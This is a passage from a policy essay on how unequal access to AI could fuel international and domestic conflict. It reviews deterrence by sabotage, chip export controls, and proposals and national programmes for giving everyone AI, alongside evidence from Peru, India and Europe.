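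Other governments would therefore have a reason to intervene in either case. They could secretly sabotage a model's training first, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Knowing this, no government would make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because both would be destroyed.

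Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work so well. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments can't reliably observe each other's progress, so one might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the situation would be dangerously unstable if companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, because missiles would be the only threat left.

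Analysts also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), writing for the research organisation RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised the proposal's threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr instead proposes mutual restraint and reassurance. That would require each government to trust the other's promises, which is the problem Fearon identified.

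Powell's model helps explain why sabotage is more likely than war. Sabotage destroys little, so even a modest shift in power could make it worthwhile. But it usually only delays a rival, whereas winning a war in the model ends the dispute permanently. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, set back Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. AI companies can restart a spoiled training run, so a government that relied on sabotage might have to repeat it, risking retaliation each time.

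### Controls on chips and models

The United States already tries to slow China's progress by controlling exports of AI chips, but its policy has changed often. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the Trump administration stopped exports in April 2025, then three months later let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to any business whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the business itself is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy such chips without a licence for 18 months, though officials disagreed about whether the loophole had existed.

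Chinese companies could also use American chips without buying them, by renting computing power in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that a rule announced on November 16 aims to close this loophole. The authorities suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of selling such access to Chinese firms.

The rule restricts chip sales to data centres run by third parties in countries under American arms embargoes, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It also requires licences for exports to five more countries, which Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. Wang (2026) explains in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the Commerce Secretary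 has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards.

Whether these controls make conflict more or less likely depends on which country would gain power without them. If China were catching up, the controls would slow the shift in power and give American leaders less reason to act. If the United States were already pulling ahead, they would enlarge the shift that Chinese leaders fear. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals make matching territorial gains. Selling chips to China would be a similar concession, but it would also strengthen a rival that might not stay peaceful.

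Governments have done less to control exports of the models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights, or learned numerical settings, of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration scrapped it in May, just before companies had to comply.

Companies set some limits on access, and governments sometimes restrict access in their own countries. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its services, wherever they were based. In 2024 Meta withheld from the European Union versions of its Llama models that could interpret images, citing uncertainty about regulation, and Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over privacy. Europeans who resent missing out on a model because of European rules have little reason to blame the United States, while Chinese companies that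 can't get American chips know that the US government stopped them.

### Countries that can't threaten the leaders

Most poorer countries could neither attack an AI superpower nor sabotage its projects, and warnings about them mostly concern inequality. In July 2026, the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reported that a UN panel had proposed a shared framework for responsible AI development because adoption was growing unevenly. In October, the senior UN official Tomas Lamanauskas said that gaps in access to AI tools and infrastructure could increase global inequality, according to EconoTimes' *UN Official Warns Unequal AI Access Could Deepen Global Inequality* (2026). The United Nations Development Programme had warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse a long period in which many poorer countries had been catching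 up.

There is good evidence that richer countries use AI more, but much less evidence that this has already slowed growth elsewhere. The World Bank thinks most developing countries can't realistically build the most advanced models in the near term, and advises them to adapt existing tools instead. That could still bring large benefits, as the maths gains from AI tutoring in Sierra Leone suggest. Some countries could lose more from automation than from poor access to AI. The Philippines, for example, has well over a million outsourcing workers whose foreign clients might replace them with AI, even if the workers have good AI assistants themselves.

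If a poor country's income grows more slowly, its risk of civil war should still fall, but more slowly. Poor countries have more civil wars, but that finding concerns a country's own income, not how far it trails the richest countries. If income per person starts at $1,000 and grows by 2% a year instead of 3%, it reaches about $1,490 after 20 years instead of $1,810, so the country still gets richer. The danger would be greater if AI destroyed a major export industry and incomes fell. No one has yet shown that a gap in AI between countries caused unrest.

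The effect on migration is also conjecture. Higher wages abroad attract migrants, so more people might leave if the income gap widens. But moving costs money, and the economist Michael Clemens has found that emigration tends to rise as poor countries get richer, until income reaches about $10,000 per person. Slower growth could therefore keep some of the poorest people at home. Programmers and engineers might be more likely to leave, because they can afford to move and would gain most from working where the best AI is available.

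The strongest evidence is that unequal access affects countries' diplomatic alignment. The Emirati AI company G42 phased out Chinese hardware and sold its stakes in Chinese companies to protect its access to American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. The November rule gives the US government similar leverage over buyers in Malaysia or Brazil, who now need its approval to get the chips. It is less clear that suppliers can change how a government votes at the UN or which side it takes in a war. Open-weight models also weaken suppliers' influence, because a supplier can refuse to ship more chips but can't easily take back a model that people have already downloaded.

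AI could also upset the balance between two smaller rivals if a powerful ally supplied one with much better military technology. If neither had nuclear weapons, a war between them might destroy little enough to meet Powell's condition, so the other country could have a reason to attack before the technology arrived. This is speculative, and countries often don't attack a rival that is growing stronger. Azerbaijan spent years buying advanced weapons, including Turkish and Israeli drones, and Armenia didn't launch a preventive war even though the military balance was shifting against it. Azerbaijan then defeated Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020.

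## Would wider access to AI reduce the danger?

Wider access would help people like Maria, the taqueria owner Frazier describes, whose chatbot stops after five exchanges. It would probably do less to calm the present backlash, because most opponents of AI complain about jobs, danger or data centres rather than limited access. Proposals for spreading the benefits of AI differ in who pays, what people receive and who stays in control.

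### Tokens, computing power or an agent for everyone

Frazier wants Congress to create an AI Access Fund. The Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases from certified AI companies, and every American would get a monthly allowance of tokens to use on any certified model. The money would come from a charge on the revenue of the largest AI developers or from the Universal Service Fund, which collects money from phone companies to support phone and internet access.

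The second source, the Universal Service Fund, looks far too small. If each allocation were worth $20 a month, the price of an ordinary subscription, covering 340 million people would cost about $82 billion a year before any discount. The fund spends roughly $8 billion a year. Spending all of it on AI access would give each person only about $2 worth of tokens a month and end the fund's subsidy for rural broadband. A charge on AI companies could raise more, though they might recover it through higher prices.

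Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested "universal basic compute" in 2024. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, and could use, sell or donate it. Because people could sell their share, the plan is partly an income scheme. If a month's share is worth $50 to a tenant and $200 to a trading firm, the tenant gains by selling but will have no AI to help when an eviction notice arrives. Altman did not work out who would pay. Frazier objects that one private company would control what everybody depends on, whereas Maria could take her tokens to another provider if her current one got worse.

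Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a basic level of help from AI agents. A government could subsidise private agents or offer a "public option", an agent of its own that anyone could use. The agent might also have a legal duty to act only in its user's interest, as a lawyer does for a client. They present these as questions for research and don't recommend a particular scheme. They warn that a government that backs a single supplier could lock citizens into that company's product and weaken competition.

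Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has proposed a plan that needs no public money. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), everyone would have free or affordable access, and people who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an auction. MediaPost quotes his claim that the auction would direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable."

An auction measures what people are willing and able to pay, which can differ greatly from how much they need something. Suppose a landlord with hundreds of flats bids $300 for extra computing power during a busy week. A tenant who needs the same capacity to keep her home can bid only $30, so the landlord gets it. The auction would probably lower prices when computers are idle, but favour richer people when capacity is short.

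Zuckerberg told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about the specific risks other people discuss. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone*, replies that giving everyone access would not distribute power, because Meta would still own the infrastructure, write the rules and supply the agents.

### Countries that already provide AI

Several governments have started to give people AI that they would otherwise have to pay for.

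| Country | Who qualifies | What they receive | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Everyone in the country | A free chatbot without usage limits, and help with public services | Three Korean consortia, with government chips and money |
| Malta | Citizens and residents aged 14 or over who finish a two-hour course | A year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft Copilot | OpenAI or Microsoft |
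| Singapore | Adult citizens who finish certain AI courses | Six months of a premium AI tool | Various companies, depending on the course |

South Korea's programme is the most ambitious, and its services are due to launch on December 15, 2026. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao lead the programme's three consortia, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Stan's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026) reports that the programme runs until 2030 and requires at least 50% domestic models. Koh's *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (2026) explains that the government wants to narrow the digital divide and also to rely less on foreign companies, which could raise their prices or withdraw their services.

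The South Korean government will supply up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips and part of the operating costs, according to TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* (2026). That is about one chip for every 100,000 residents, so the consortia will need many more of their own if most of the country uses the service heavily. The government has not disclosed the total cost.

It is unclear how good South Korea's public AI service will be. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) reported the science minister as saying it would be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services. A day later, The Korea Herald reported him as saying its quality would match global companies' services. An assistant that is 90% as good may be adequate for a tax form, but a tenant who uses it against a landlord with a better one could still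 lose.

People may not use a free public AI service. About a quarter of South Koreans already pay for AI, and President Lee Jae-myung has said that a public service without a clear advantage over private ones would struggle to keep its users (吳, 2026, *南韓推全民免費公共AI 串聯行政服務搶攻數位轉型*). Kakao hopes to have 10 million monthly users by the end of 2027, about a fifth of the population. SK Telecom's consortium will also offer agents by phone call and text message for people who find apps difficult (Nam, 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*). This could reach people whom a free subscription would not.

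In May, OpenAI and the Maltese government announced free access to ChatGPT Plus in Malta (OpenAI, 2026) for people who finish a literacy course (Government of Malta, *Malta first in the world*, 2026). More than 29,000 people started the course in the first seven weeks and 15,839 completed it, according to BusinessNow.mt. Those who completed it make up just under 3% of the population. GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?* reports that about 46.5% of people in Malta used generative AI before the programme, so many of the subscriptions may have gone to people who were already comfortable with it. The head of the agency running the programme called the subscription a carrot to get people through the course. The agency had also trained older people to teach their peers in parish churches, which is more likely to reach those who had never tried a chatbot.

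Singapore's free access lasts six months, according to Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage*, and Malta has not decided whether to fund a second year. When free access ends, people who have built their work around a paid assistant will have to pay for it themselves or lose it, which may anger them more than never having had it.

Some programmes are for schools, such as OpenAI's work with the governments of Estonia and Greece. Estonia planned to begin with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades in September 2025. Even if all pupils in a school system get the same assistant, richer families can still pay for a better one at home.

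### Sharing the ownership of AI companies

A tenant could have an excellent AI assistant and still resent the fortunes that AI companies make. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that addresses this complaint. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI (Quartz, 2026).

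The shares would go into a public fund worth about $7 trillion at current valuations. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could try to block decisions it thought harmful. Sanders expects a 5% annual dividend to pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But each year, the companies would have to pay the fund that much, or the fund would have to sell some of its shares.

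Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would not have spent money on the shares, but the fund would own half of each company and would therefore bear half of any loss in its value. If share prices fell by 60%, the same 5% dividend would pay about $410 a person. People who had come to rely on $1,000 might feel wronged. Public ownership could also give voters and the government a reason to oppose safety rules that would reduce profits.

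In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to such a fund, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). Alaska has saved oil revenue since 1976 in a public fund now worth $91 billion. It is an imperfect precedent because Alaska saved money the state had received, whereas Sanders would take shares from existing owners, who would probably fight the bill in court.

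Sharing ownership could also widen access, since a $1,000 dividend would more than cover a $20-a-month subscription, but many people would reasonably spend the money on rent. The plan is meant to make the results of AI seem fairer, and it would leave the access gap largely as it is.

### Why equal access can't give everyone an advantage

Suppose Amina and Ben apply for the same job. Without AI, her application would score 70 and his would score 60. Ben then pays for an assistant that adds 20 points.

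| Amina's AI | Amina's score | Ben's score | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 80 | Ben |
| The same assistant as Ben's | 90 | 80 | Amina |
| A free assistant that adds 5 points | 75 | 80 | Ben |
| A free assistant that adds 15 points | 85 | 80 | Amina |

Giving Amina the same assistant removes Ben's advantage, so she gets the job, as she would have if neither had used AI. The assistant can't give both of them an advantage, because they are competing for one job. If employers learn that everyone's application has improved, they may also pay less attention to applications, as employers on Freelancer.com did with cover letters.

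A guaranteed minimum, or floor, can help Amina without matching the best AI, as long as it keeps Ben's extra advantage smaller than her original lead of 10 points. The better free assistant does this. But if the paid assistant improves next year and adds 30 points instead of 20, Ben wins again with 90. The floor therefore has to rise as better models appear, or it will stop helping people at the bottom compete, even though they have lost nothing.

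Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of access also doesn't limit how much more some people can buy. In Singapore in March 2026, monthly subscriptions ranged from S$11 to S$300 for ChatGPT and from about S$11 to S$360 for Google's plans, according to Malay Mail. If the government bought everyone an S$11 plan, some people could still pay for the most expensive one.

Unequal access matters less for benefits that don't depend on what others have, such as a medical warning. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of access could therefore make many people's lives much better and still leave them losing lawsuits and competitions for jobs to people with better AI.

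A government could close the whole gap by giving everyone the strongest models. But some of them could help people attack computer systems or make weapons, so companies already restrict certain versions. Most people don't need those abilities, so a widely available model with good safeguards would meet most needs.

Governments could also limit how powerful anyone's agent may be, though Sharp and colleagues warn that this could slow innovation. A limit would make competition more equal partly by taking useful help away from people with the most powerful agents, including doctors and researchers whose work benefits others.

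### Which part of the argument each proposal would break

Unequal access leads to conflict only if the gap lasts, changes what people achieve, seems unfair and prompts organised action. Preventing any one of these would block this path to conflict.

| Proposal | What it could weaken | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Frazier's token floor | The gap at the bottom | Better or more AI for those who pay |
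| Altman's universal basic compute | The gap, or poverty if people sell their shares | Dependence on one company |
| A public agent with a duty to its user | The gap at the bottom, and the harm it does in dealings with companies and officials | Opponents with better private agents |
| Zuckerberg's free versions and auction | The gap at the bottom | An advantage for the highest bidders |
| Courses with free subscriptions | The gap in both access and skill | People who don't finish, or can't pay afterwards |
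| South Korea's public service | The gap at the bottom and reliance on foreign firms | Better paid services |
| Sanders's wealth fund | The belief that AI's rewards are unfair | Most of the gap in access |

None of these proposals would directly make it harder for angry people to organise, and none would necessarily end a backlash that has other causes. A worker who loses a job to AI, for example, may welcome $1,000 a year, but it would replace very little of a salary.

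Some people would also resent being given access to AI. Most Americans who don't use chatbots say lack of interest is a major reason, and a government that gave them tokens might seem to be pushing AI on them with public money. They would have more reason to resent it if public offices then closed their counters and expected everyone to use an agent. Sharp and colleagues warn that services designed around agents could shut out people who don't have them. Keeping a telephone line and a human official would protect people who refuse AI as well as those who can't use it.

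### Laptops in Peru

Giving people technology doesn't guarantee they will benefit. One Laptop per Child, a programme that distributed cheap computers to schoolchildren, offers some of the best evidence, because researchers in Peru randomly chose which rural primary schools received them first.

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) examined 318 schools after about 15 months. In schools that received laptops, computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18. Mathematics and language scores did not improve, although pupils did somewhat better on tests of general cognitive skills.

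A follow-up by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, *Laptops in the Long Run*, used records from 531 schools over ten years and found no significant effect on school results, on whether pupils finished primary or secondary school, or on whether they went to university. It found some evidence that pupils in the schools with laptops progressed more slowly from one grade to the next. The programme improved pupils' computer skills, so it narrowed a gap in using technology but not the gap in education. Teachers received some training but made little use of the laptops in class.

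An AI tutor can explain a mistake and adjust its questions, which those laptops could not do, so the result doesn't show that free AI would fail. But the result supports the lesson from the AI tutoring trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee that teachers and regular use matter a lot. Free accounts could even cause new disappointment if a government promised that they would give poor children an equal chance and exam results then stayed the same.

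### Public work and violence in India

The Peruvian trial measured educational outcomes but not unrest. The closest comparison with evidence on violence may be India's rural employment guarantee, which promised each rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. The government introduced it in stages from 2006, generally starting with poorer districts, while Maoist insurgents were fighting the state in parts of central and eastern India.

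In *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, Fetzer (2020) studied whether a public work programme changed the effect of poor monsoon rains on violence. Before the programme, a bad monsoon reduced rural incomes and led to more violence. Once people could earn money from public work, bad rains no longer had much effect on conflict. The programme worked as insurance, and Fetzer found that violence remained lower over time.

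*Guns and Butter?* (Khanna and Zimmermann, 2017) compares districts that only just qualified for early access to the programme with districts that only just missed it. In the short run, attacks by the police increased in the districts that qualified, and so did insurgents' attacks on civilians. One explanation that fits this pattern is that people who benefited from the programme gave the police more information, which helped the police find insurgents, and the insurgents then punished suspected informers.

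Both findings can be right. Khanna and Zimmermann measured what happened soon after the programme arrived, while Fetzer examined over a longer period how it changed the effects of bad weather. A public benefit may make people less willing to fight and still provoke an armed group that fears losing their support.

Free AI would not have the same effect as paid work. A farmer whose crop has failed can buy food with a day's wages, but would have to find a buyer for AI tokens before they could pay for food. An AI agent might help the farmer claim benefits or find work, if either is available. Sanders's dividend would be more like the Indian programme because it provides money, but it would not rise when someone lost a job or had a bad harvest.

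### Paying for access by cutting something else

*Austerity and Anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) examined budget cuts and unrest in Europe between 1919 and 2008. Demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions were more common when governments cut spending. Tax rises had small, statistically insignificant effects. Recessions alone did not seem to explain the link between spending cuts and unrest, but governments don't cut budgets at random, so other causes remain possible.

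If the pattern applies to AI, how a government pays for access could matter as much as the access itself. A tax on AI companies would be less likely to cause unrest than cuts to pensions or rural broadband. Frazier's second funding option could therefore anger some of the people his token floor is meant to help. The comparison is limited because most of the budget cuts in the study were much larger than the cost of a few million AI subscriptions.

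### Better access for a government's opponents

People who get good AI can use it to oppose the government that gave it to them. Wider access might therefore reduce anger about AI but make it easier for tenants to organise against high rents. Mobile phones similarly helped people in Africa to protest during economic downturns.

In a democracy, wider access to AI could lead to more backlash but less violence, so a successful access programme might be followed by more protests and stricter laws. A government that judged the programme by how few protests there were could wrongly conclude that it had failed.

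A public assistant also gives the state more information about its users. South Korea's service will detect people's locations to offer relevant help, and Lee has suggested paying users a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI. These features could be useful in a country with strong privacy laws and independent courts, but in an authoritarian state the police could use the same kind of service to find out who had asked for help with a protest.

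The legal duty that Sharp and colleagues discuss, which would require an agent to act only for its user, could offer some protection if courts could enforce it against the government. Frazier's tokens would protect people differently, by letting them choose a company that officials don't control. A group planning a rent strike might reasonably prefer a weaker assistant if the stronger one belonged to the state.
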